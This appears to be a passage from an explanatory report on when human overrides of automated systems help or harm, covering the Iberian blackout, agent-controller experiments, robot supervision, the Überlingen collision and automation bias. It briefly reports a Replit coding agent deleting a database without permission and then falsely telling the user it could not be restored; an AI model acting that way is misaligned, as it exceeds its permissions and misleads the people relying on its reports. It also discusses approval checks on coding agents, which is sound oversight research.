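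The timing supports that ranking. The slides describe the voltage after the measures as higher but still within the operating range. One minute before the blackout, the oscillations had faded and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network was below 420 kilovolts, under Spain's upper limit of 435. The operators had therefore reduced the safety margin without pushing the voltage past its limit.

Many renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants of this type cut their output by about 500 megawatts, which by Albustami and Taha's calculation removed about 100 megavars of absorption. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, removing another 165 megavars. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. Twenty-four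 seconds after the transformer disconnected, the last alternating-current lines to France had opened. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff did not have enough time to switch in the rest by hand.

The operators could also have been watching the wrong voltage. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kilovolts, well within limits. But relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high even when the voltage on the grid's side looks normal. Operators who see only the grid's side will overestimate how much margin a correction leaves.

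### Did the grid operators commit an override error?

That depends on whether they had a better option at the time, and the organisations that have commented on this have their own interests. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, criticises the operators most. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities that own Spanish power stations, sponsored the review, and it draws on the panel's earlier factual report, not the final one. ENTSO-E, on the other hand, represents grid operators, and Red Eléctrica had a member on the panel, although experts from unaffected Austrian and Hungarian operators led it. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing.

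EPRI argues that the measures treated symptoms, since oscillations kept returning that morning. It says that starting generators equipped with stabilisers, devices tuned to damp such swings, generally works better than reconnecting lines, and it asks why nobody brought hydroelectric plants online for this purpose. It also cites damping ratios near zero as a sign that the mitigation was relatively ineffective. This evidence is weak, because EPRI measured damping during the oscillations, when a low value is expected, whereas Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tracked it until the swings ended. EPRI's point about hydroelectric plants is stronger, because they might have damped the swings without adding lightly loaded lines.

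EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control during the morning. The software that helps operators assess the grid typically runs every five or ten minutes, or on request, so a rapid series of actions can outpace it. An operator who switches again before the software reflects the last action is much like the manager who reordered hoses. EPRI doesn't establish that this happened in Spain, and it notes that public reports don't document which tools the control room had.

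The benefit of reconnecting a line also depends on how much power is flowing. In a simulation of a textbook network with four generators, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues doubled the number of lines between two regions. With a heavy flow of about 500 megawatts, damping rose from 2.4% to 6.2%. With a light flow of about 85 megawatts, it rose only from 4.9% to 5.3%. An extra line is also most likely to raise voltage when flow is light. If the Spanish grid behaved in the same way, cutting exports made each later reconnection add less damping and made it more likely to raise voltage. The simulated network is too small to establish what happened in Spain, but the result is a reason to study the combination of export cuts and reconnections.

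This evidence doesn't establish that the operators made an override error. They followed a protocol that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed on, it countered the immediate problem, and the voltage they could see stayed within limits. It is easier to fault the protocol than the operators. UKERC treats the blackout as a warning to check established procedures for unintended consequences as a power system changes. Companies that write standing instructions for correcting AI agents will also need to recheck them as their systems change.

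### How often does stepping in repair a group, and how often does it break one?

The Spanish measures fixed one thing and weakened another, but a single incident can't show how often that happens. Experiments with language models can, because researchers can run the same group many times and know the right answer. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested what happens when a controller intervenes in a group's discussion. The controllers were programs, so the study is about the effect of intervening in a group of agents, not about human judgement.

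The agents first answered a question independently, and their majority answer became the starting point. A controller could then tell an agent to explore another line of reasoning, or to revise or justify its answer. It could also accept answers and combine them. Kwak based three controllers on theories of human leadership. One checked every answer against a standard and sent back those that failed. Another set a common goal and gave the agents different lines of reasoning to explore. The third reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed and closed it once two out of three agreed.

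Two rates describe the result. Recovery is the probability that the final answer is right when the first majority was wrong. Breakage is the probability that the final answer is wrong when the first majority was right. If the first majority is right with probability p, and r and b stand for recovery and breakage, the intervention changes the group's accuracy by

(1 − p)r − pb

A corrective action can lower accuracy when a group is usually right, because it has few errors to repair and many correct answers to spoil. Suppose a controller repairs 30% of wrong majority answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If the group starts out right 60% of the time, the controller raises accuracy by 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. If the group starts out right 90% of the time, the same controller lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. To raise accuracy in the second case, it would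 have to repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Kwak tested three controllers on three families of openly available models and four types of task. Only two of the 36 results were more accurate than the agents' first vote, and both came from one model on questions about social norms, where the first majority was unreliable. Only one of these, from the controller that adapted to disagreement, also beat agents that discussed the question without a controller, by eight percentage points. A controller that chose among the same actions by an arbitrary rule recovered no better than a majority vote.

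Kwak concludes that intervention helps only when the first majority is unreliable, the group can reach the right answer, and ordinary discussion would not get it there. Many results show controllers failing to help where the theory predicts they will fail. But the evidence that they do help under these conditions comes from only one model and one type of task, so Kwak calls that claim a hypothesis.

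A human manager could do better or worse than these controllers. She may know something no agent knows, such as that a loading door has jammed, which would raise her recovery rate. She may also be confidently wrong, and agents that defer to her would then abandon a correct answer. The formula still applies to her, with her own rates of recovery and breakage.

### When waiting is the greater danger

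In some failures, however, delay does far more harm than a clumsy correction. The operators in Spain had reason to fear oscillations. On 10 August 1996, a swing in the power flow between Oregon and California grew from about 25 megawatts to 1,600 in roughly seventy seconds, and much of the western American grid went down. The swing doubled about every twelve seconds, so if an operator had spent a minute of that time checking before acting, it would have grown about 35-fold. Several western grid companies still have standing instructions to switch in lines or other equipment when such oscillations appear.

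Whether a problem grows or fades is therefore the most important thing to find out. Watching a queue in an aisle for ten minutes does little harm because the queue often clears by itself, whereas an oscillation with negative damping never does. The delay before a correction takes effect also matters, because the problem keeps growing in the meantime. If an error doubles every d minutes, and a person waits w minutes before making a correction that takes T minutes to work, the error will be 2^((w+T)/d) times its original size when the correction takes effect.

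There is also good reason to act at once when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a payment agent has begun to pay the same invoices twice and the company can't recall the money. Pausing the agent only delays some legitimate payments by an hour, so the manager should pause it even if she doesn't yet understand the fault. The case for acting at once is weaker if the pause itself does lasting damage, for instance by leaving a half-finished transfer that nobody can complete.

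A correction is less likely to make things worse if it undoes a recent change. On 6 April 2026, engineers in the eastern American grid disconnected a line to work on a switch while another line nearby was already out of service. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that oscillations appeared over a wide area and died away when the line went back into service. Reconnecting the line didn't require a full explanation of the oscillations, because the grid had been stable with it connected shortly before. There is less assurance that undoing a change will work with groups of AI agents, because they may already have acted on the change, and reversing it won't reverse those actions.

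Acting at once is also safer if earlier corrections have already taken effect and the new one doesn't use margin that something else needs. In Spain these considerations conflicted, because the oscillations had to be countered quickly but the measures against them used up voltage margin. An operator in that position can still act immediately but choose the measure that uses the least margin, then restore that margin before doing anything else.

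Some failures happen too fast for any human decision. The panel found that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds before the Iberian collapse, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise, as Albustami and Taha note. In such cases, the useful human decision is what to let the automatic controls do without human approval, and it is made weeks earlier.

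## Why do different people give the same agents conflicting instructions?

A correction that would work on its own can fail because someone else is correcting the same system. The two warehouse managers contradict each other because one wants punctual vans and the other wants less overtime. People who want the same thing also give conflicting instructions, because they differ in how long they will let an agent struggle before stepping in, or because one knows something the other doesn't yet know.

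These conflicts take three forms, which differ mainly in who receives both instructions and could therefore notice the contradiction.

| Conflict | Example in the warehouse | Who receives both instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people command the same agent | One manager tells the staffing agent to keep aisle 9 full, and the other tells it to send people home | The staffing agent |
| Two people command different agents whose work interacts | One manager tells the stock agent to move the hoses to aisle 4, and the other tells the staffing agent to keep twelve people in aisle 9 | Nobody |
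| A person contradicts an automated instruction | The routing agent sends a picker to aisle 4, and a manager tells him to stay where he is | The picker |

An agent that receives both instructions could ask which one to follow, although leading models handled conflicting aims badly in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. When the managers instruct different agents, each agent correctly follows a clear instruction, but twelve people still end up in an aisle with no hoses. The managers will notice only if one of them compares the results.

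The evidence on these conflicts comes from simulated robots, coding agents with one user each, and aviation. None of it involves several people commanding a group of AI agents.

### Novices and experts step in at different times

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. In each tunnel, the robot ran into a problem the researchers had planned, such as getting stuck at a dead end. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

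Novices intervened earlier than intermediate or experienced participants. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a stopped robot, whereas experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself and intervened closer to the planned failure. Robots helped by experienced or intermediate participants then covered more ground than a robot left alone. Help from novices made no detectable difference (p = 0.13). In the third tunnel, where the robot's only fault was choosing a poor route late in the run, it did better alone than with human help.

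The published p-values make these differences look more certain than they are. Each participant supplied four runs, but the analysis treated the 108 runs as if each came from a different person. Only five participants were experienced, so one or two unusual people could also have shifted the result.

No participants in the study shared a robot, but if a novice and an expert did, the novice would often send a command while the expert was deliberately waiting. The screen doesn't show a decision to wait, so the novice could not tell whether the expert was waiting or not paying attention. Comparing their confidence would not settle the disagreement, because novices and experienced participants were about equally confident. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2.

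As people gain experience with coding agents, they also supervise them differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, its coding agent. In these figures, a turn is the stretch of work from the user's message until the agent stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
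| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced people step in more often here, unlike in the robot study, but in both studies the less experienced people exercise control earlier. A new user who approves every action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong.

Experience may not be the only cause. People still using the agent after 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start, and some of the rise in automatic approval probably comes from users who changed a default setting. The approval figures are also dated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would replace approval prompts in new sessions on several paid plans, unless the user had chosen otherwise.

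People also differ in how much work each instruction starts. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, a typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert led to about twelve. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not practice with the tool. Claude rated expertise from the transcripts, partly by how precisely people gave directions, so some of the link between expertise and the number of actions may come from the rating method.

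Two supervisors can agree about everything else and still get in each other's way if one assigns whole jobs and the other corrects single moves. Suppose the evening manager tells the staffing agent to staff the aisles until closing time, and the day manager then corrects one of its moves. The agent may treat her correction as a single exception or as a rule for the rest of the evening, and the evening manager doesn't know she made it.

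### Two operators with no rule for sharing the work

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, describes a 2010 experiment in which pairs of people commanded the same robots without being told how to divide the work. The robots searched a simulated site for explosives. Some participants had six robots that searched buildings for bombs, and others also had eight that cleared mines outdoors. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Partners saw the same map and could message each other. If they gave a robot opposing commands, it followed the last one.

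| Result after 20 minutes | One operator | Two operators together |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, with bomb robots only | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines found, with both kinds of robot | 28.0 | 30.5 |

The second person therefore raised the bomb count by about 42% and the mine count by 9%. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gains to the task, since there were only five buildings to search and the last mines were scattered and hard to find. Opposing commands could also have limited the gains, but the results include no count of them. Working in pairs did make the job easier. With both kinds of robot, people in pairs answered 42% more questions in a side task than people working alone and reported less time pressure.

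Many pairs avoided conflict by specialising. On average, the partner who found more mines in each pair found 26.1, and the other found 4.4. Pairs that specialised more in mines also found more of them, with a correlation of 0.89. However, the researchers measured specialisation as the difference between the numbers of mine robots the two partners controlled, so a pair that used few mine robots could not score high on specialisation, however clearly it divided the work. Some of the correlation may come from this measure.

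The participants were also unusually well placed to cooperate. Nine of the sixteen pairs were married couples and the rest were friends, whereas two managers who overlap for an hour a day may hardly know each other. Dividing up the agents would also help the managers less than it helped these pairs. The robots acted independently, so one partner's commands seldom interfered with the other's, except that mines at the doors had to be cleared before a bomb robot could enter. In the warehouse, the manager who takes the stock agent will keep changing the conditions for the one who takes the staffing agent.

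### How an outdated view overwrites a newer one

Having agents follow the most recent command is simple, and it works well if the person who gave it also has the latest information. Often someone else has that information. Suppose two managers check their screens at half past two and then turn to other things.

| Time | Event | People in aisle 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | Both managers see twelve people in aisle 9 | 12 |
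| 2:32 | A driver phones the day manager to say that his van is early, and she sends four people to the loading doors | 8 |
| 2:34 | The evening manager, whose screen still shows twelve, wants two more for a rush order and tells the agent to put fourteen people in aisle 9 | 14 |

The evening manager wanted to add two people to aisle 9 but has added six. Four of them are the people his colleague needed at the doors, so he has cancelled her instruction without knowing she gave it. If the agent had combined both wishes, aisle 9 would have ten people and the van would have its crew.

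The chance that a manager's view is out of date depends on how old the view is and how often the records change. If changes come at random, on average once every m minutes, the chance that at least one has occurred since the manager looked w minutes ago is 1 − e^(−w/m). For a view four minutes old, that is 33% if a change comes every ten minutes on average, and 86% if agents are also changing the records and a change comes every two minutes. Most of those changes won't matter to a given instruction, but the manager can't tell which ones do without looking again.

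A relative instruction, such as "two more people in aisle 9", would have worked here because it adds to whatever the day manager has done. But relative instructions fail when both managers respond to the same problem. If each sees a queue and takes four people out of the aisle, eight leave and only four remain.

An instruction is safer if it includes the information it was based on, such as "fourteen people in aisle 9, if there are still twelve". The agent would find eight, leave them where they are and return the question to the evening manager. Database software has long used such checks to prevent lost updates. Automated controllers need them too. In the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, one controller replaced another's newer plan with an older one. But the check catches only changes recorded in the database. If the driver had phoned and the day manager had not yet moved anyone,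 the count would still be twelve and the evening manager's instruction would go through. He would learn about the van only by talking to the day manager.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Shortly before, a human controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend while an automatic device told them to climb. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), describes the conflict second by second.

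Both aircraft were cruising at about 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre. Each carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that warns of nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, issues an advisory to climb or descend. The two devices coordinate their initial climb or descend advisories so that the aircraft move apart.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
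| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev begins to descend, its TCAS issues an advisory to climb and the Boeing's TCAS one to descend; the Boeing's pilot complies |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot on the Tupolev says that the advisory is to climb, and the instructor in command answers, "He is guiding us down" |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
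| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS issues an advisory to climb faster, and the crew continue to descend |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The devices did not transmit their advisories to the ground, so the controller could learn of them only by radio. The Boeing crew's report coincided with a call from a third aircraft on another frequency he was handling. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend and believed he had solved the problem. So when he repeated his order, he was contradicting a seven-second-old automated plan that the Boeing was already following.

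The Tupolev's crew did not know that the Boeing had an advisory to descend, although a thorough knowledge of TCAS would have let them infer it. The controller also told them the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left. The Boeing's crew had no contradictory order to weigh, but they could not know whether the Tupolev would follow its own advisory. The TCAS units had no data about the controller's order. TCAS can reverse its advisories if a crew flies the wrong way, but only under conditions that include a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. Those conditions never arose because both aircraft were descending together.

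The controller's order came too late to preserve the required distance between the aircraft, but BFU concludes that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The two TCAS advisories would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

Decisions about other equipment in Zurich had already removed several chances to notice the danger. Technicians working on the radar system had put it in a reduced mode, which switched off a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict more than two minutes ahead could not reach Zurich. The second Zurich controller was resting, as was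 usual on quiet nights. None of these people gave either aircraft an instruction, but their choices combined, as two managers' commands to different agents can.

### Deciding in advance which instruction wins

The Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between the instructions, and the written rules conflicted. One paragraph of the aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. Another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, and international guidance left pilots free to use their best judgement. The decision to keep descending was probably an override error, because the manual did prohibit it. But the BFU considers it understandable that the instructor thought he was right, and it lists the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

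In October 2002 it recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it, unless doing so is too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. International procedures for pilots now give advisories priority over controllers' instructions. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

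The rule works because it applies to the pilots, the only people who have both instructions. Controllers already had a rule not to interfere with an aircraft once its pilot had reported an advisory, but it didn't help here because the controller never learned of the advisory. A rule of following the latest command would have been even worse, since it would have sent the Tupolev down, up, down and up again within 35 seconds.

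BFU argues that TCAS should take priority because it issues an advisory only when other means of separation have failed, and at that point the pilots have no better basis for a decision. TCAS also gives the two aircraft matching instructions, and a person who can't see both advisories is likely to break the match by intervening. A staffing agent's recommendation has neither advantage, so the case for TCAS doesn't show that automated instructions should generally outrank human ones. In the warehouse, an automatic stop at a jammed loading door could reasonably outrank both managers, while a manager's order to a picker could outrank the routing agent. Whatever the order of priority, the picker has to know it before he needs it.

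### One person in command or several independent judgements?

Giving one person command of the agents prevents opposing orders and stops a colleague from unknowingly cancelling a newer order. It also speeds up decisions. The controller's first order came 43 seconds before the collision, which left too little time for a discussion.

But a lone commander has nobody to catch his mistakes. The same Zurich controller had misjudged a separation in 2001, also while working alone, and BFU treats the lack of a second person as a weakness of the system in both cases. It recommended having at least two controllers on duty at all times, one planning ahead and the other directing the aircraft, which adds a second person's judgement while keeping a single source of commands.

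Concentrating authority in one person can also cause a correct objection to be ignored. The copilot who pointed out the climb advisory had no official function on the flight. He questioned the descent at once and repeated the advisory when it strengthened, but the instructor had decided, and none of the other three people in the cockpit took up the point.

A second judgement is most useful when it catches errors that the first one misses. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject a coding agent's commands, and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these dangerous commands (13.6%), while the company's automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 that the check missed. They should have caught about sixteen if their errors had been independent of the check's. Blocking every command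 that either the tester or the check rejected would have stopped 89.6% of them, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own work, so the figures may understate what a careful second person adds. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Someone who reviews a few important decisions would probably do better than someone who has to approve every action. Claude Code's users already seem to work this way. They reject 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

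Adding supervisors also adds false alarms if each can stop a plan alone. If a supervisor wrongly stops a sound plan with probability f, and k supervisors err independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f at 10%, three supervisors would stop a sound plan 27% of the time. That is acceptable if a stop does little harm, such as briefly delaying a payment, but not if stopping halfway does damage. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut false stops to 2.8%, but it takes longer and lets through dangers that only one supervisor has noticed.

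Disagreement between supervisors is therefore useful before anyone gives a command, while there is still time to ask each other's reasons. If the day manager objects to putting fourteen people in aisle 9, the driver's phone call is the most valuable part of her objection. One of the managers can then give the agent a single instruction that takes the call into account. The disagreement does harm if each manager instead sends the agent a conflicting command.

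Some disagreements will remain even when everyone has the same information. The managers can agree on every fact about the queue, the vans and the rush order and still differ over whether a punctual departure is worth an hour of overtime. Someone above both of them has to decide which matters more, preferably before the shifts overlap.

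## How are agents' recommendations misread, and how often do overrides help?

The person with the final say over AI agents usually relies on what the agents recommend, ask or report. Suppose a warehouse's staffing agent recommends moving four people from aisle 9 to the loading doors. The evening manager can accept the recommendation when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. He can also misunderstand a question from the agent or the confidence score beside its recommendation. Even if he understands all of it, he may not see that the move will leave a rush order without pickers.

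A person who trusted an agent exactly as much as it deserved would accept fewer wrong recommendations and reject fewer right ones, but could still misunderstand a message or miss a consequence. Nearly all the measurements of these mistakes and the evidence on whether overrides help come from studies of people working with a single algorithm.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to check automated advice too little. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag. The evening manager makes an error of commission if he approves a bad move because the agent recommended it. He makes an error of omission if he never checks the loading doors because no agent has raised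 an alarm.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured errors of commission among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts gave an estimate, saw the AI's advice and could then revise it. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side 67 times. They corrected a wrong estimate in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right one in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

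The study found an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). This probably understates how susceptible the experts were, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with them. The rate must have been higher among cases where wrong advice contradicted a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These figures are only descriptive, because there was too little usable data for a statistical test.

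People also leave wrong suggestions uncorrected because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Professional training does not fully protect people from wrong suggestions either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI showed them a visual explanation.

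Agents can also be wrong about their own systems. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database without permission while working for Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for entrepreneurs. The agent then told him nobody could restore the data, but Replit's saved checkpoints reversed the deletion. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a company spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated" and that Replit had since made it search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

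That is the company's own account, but the successful restoration supports its main point. A user who believes such a message may give up on the data or start rebuilding it by hand, when restoring it would be better. The message is also hard to disprove from inside the conversation, because a user who believes it is less likely to try the restoration.

### Rejecting a right recommendation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2014) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing them make the same mistake. Distrusting an inaccurate algorithm isn't algorithm aversion, and a manager who ignores a jam alarm after five false alarms in a row isn't necessarily showing it either. *Trusting the Tool* notes,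 though, that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation that would help them.

A more recent experiment shows that people may reject good advice without having seen it fail. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered questions, saw AI recommendations they knew were 85% accurate, and could then revise their answers. Some participants had reason to care how they looked to others, although nothing of value depended on it. They followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the other participants and were less accurate (78.2% versus 80.9%).

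These figures allow a rough estimate of x, the accuracy of the answers people gave in place of the extra recommendations they rejected: 0.045 × (0.85 − x) = 0.027, so x is about 25%. This assumes that the rejected recommendations were as accurate as the rest, but people may have rejected them mainly on harder questions. The overall loss in accuracy doesn't depend on that assumption. A similar result in a company would suggest that staff sometimes override an agent to show that they do more than approve its recommendations.

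The same person can trust an agent too much in one case and too little in the next. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people often blend their own judgement with the algorithm's. Suppose the stock agent forecasts sales of 100 hoses and the manager expects 140, so she settles on 120. She has given the agent too much weight if she expects 140 because she heard about a promotion that isn't in its data, but too little if she is guessing.

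### Mistaking what a question or a confidence score means

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car then requested remote assistance, in which a human elsewhere gives advice but the car keeps control of its driving. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

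NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the American transport accident investigators, describes the sequence of events but doesn't determine the cause. There was no crash. The assistant may have misread the question, misjudged the video or lacked a clear view. Three other vehicles passed the bus before the car sent its question, and a fourth passed before the answer arrived. This could have suggested to the assistant that the bus wasn't loading, but that is speculation.

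The question was flawed regardless of what the assistant saw. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either part was false. It was also phrased as a question of fact, although the answer decided an action. Someone who reads it as a request to label a picture may take less care than someone who reads it as "Is it safe and legal for me to pass?"

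The car had correctly stopped, and the human assistant's answer reversed that decision. The answer was an intervention, not an override, but it may still have been an override error, depending on what the assistant could see. Waymo's design may be partly responsible because it allowed a one-word answer to release the car. A month earlier, Waymo had told the American road safety regulator that it would recall 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB is investigating the January case along with other reports of Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin.

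People make a similar mistake with confidence scores, which they tend to read as the chance that a recommendation will work. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded aircraft in a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Half of them also saw a confidence score with each recommendation. The score was the natural logarithm of the probability with which the adviser's trained program had selected that action, so a probability of 90% gave a score of about −0.11 and a probability of 50% gave about −0.69.

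Such a number measures how strongly the program favours one action over the others, not how likely the action is to win the game. A badly trained program can strongly favour a bad move, and Parakh and Feigh deliberately used poorly trained advisers in some games. Each adviser also received data only from its own part of the map, so the defence adviser could have a high score for sending three aircraft without any information about whether the attack needed them more. A warehouse manager with a staffing agent and a routing agent could easily side with whichever has the higher score, although these scores don't measure which agent has the better plan for the whole floor.

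### Approving a change without seeing what it affects

An approver can fully understand a recommendation and still not know what else the change will affect. This became a public concern in November 2026, when outages hit several large American organisations within a week, including JPMorgan Chase, whose failure also disrupted other banks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose internal network was affected.

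In a 17 November statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, argued that AI was finding weaknesses at "unprecedented speed", which pressed companies and agencies to patch them immediately and often all at once. A spokesperson for his team went further and linked botched patches to the NSA and banking outages, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026). On this account, people approved and installed fixes for real flaws, and some of the fixes broke something else, but no agent went out of control.

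Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." The growing number of fixes makes this worse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage would rise from 16% to 75%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and no organisation uses all of Microsoft's products, but the calculation shows how outages could multiply even if staff were as careful as before. Less time for testing would raise the risk further.

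None of this establishes what caused the bank and NSA outages. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug. The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and did not mention AI. A hurried patch is consistent with either explanation, but neither confirms it. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that his statement gave no technical findings and established no common cause.

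Other reports of the link add less support than readers might expect from how many there are. Stanciuc cites a Washington Sun article in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress the same explanation. But Warner had spoken to experts at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, according to the Virginia radio station WVTF (2026), so his account and the article may come from the same few conversations. Vicens and Anand (2026) report in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* that the head of the American bank regulator called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident". According to *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, an ABC News report carried by WSB Radio, some experts later told ABC that the patching explanation was plausible, but one said that nobody had fully explained anything.

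A failure in the same week shows why caution is sensible. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs in the United States, and people soon grouped this with the other outages. Warner excluded it from his explanation because it came from physical upgrades to the network, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports from congressional hearings that a technician installed a new device at a small site in Arkansas despite a configuration problem he had also encountered three weeks earlier. The cable was faulty, and a default setting on the device helped flood the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every five seconds.

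Technicians had already installed 68 such devices elsewhere without trouble, so nobody considered this one risky. Apparently no AI was involved, but the mistake resembles the one Shah describes. Someone went ahead with a local change that looked routine, without seeing that it could affect the whole country.

Even if hurried patches caused the bank outages, approving them wasn't necessarily an override error. The organisations knew that attackers could use similar AI tools to find the same flaws. Risking an hour without banking services to prevent a serious theft may be reasonable if the approver had no safer option, such as testing the most intrusive patches first.

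### The arithmetic of overriding

Reducing some of the mistakes described so far makes others more common. A company that tells staff to question its agents more will catch more wrong decisions but also overturn more right ones. Whether it gains depends on how many of each there are.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. A person reviews them all, corrects 40 of the 50 errors and changes 95 of the right decisions into wrong ones. That leaves 950 + 40 − 95 = 895 right decisions, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89.5%. If she had spoiled only 40 right decisions, accuracy would have stayed at 95%.

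She catches 80% of the errors and leaves 90% of the right decisions alone, but whether she improves accuracy depends on how often the decisions were right to begin with, as with the controllers that intervened in groups of agents. With nineteen right decisions for every wrong one, she improves accuracy only if she is more than nineteen times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. This means more than half of the overrides that affect accuracy must be correct, but only 40 of her 135 are, or about 30%.

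The problem gets worse as the agent improves. If a new version gets 990 decisions right and she reviews it with the same skill, she corrects 8 of the 10 errors and spoils 99 right decisions, leaving 899 right. The agent's accuracy has risen by four percentage points, but accuracy after her review has risen by less than half a point. She would do better to override less often and only with good reason. With the original agent, correcting just 20 errors and spoiling 10 right decisions would raise accuracy to 96%.

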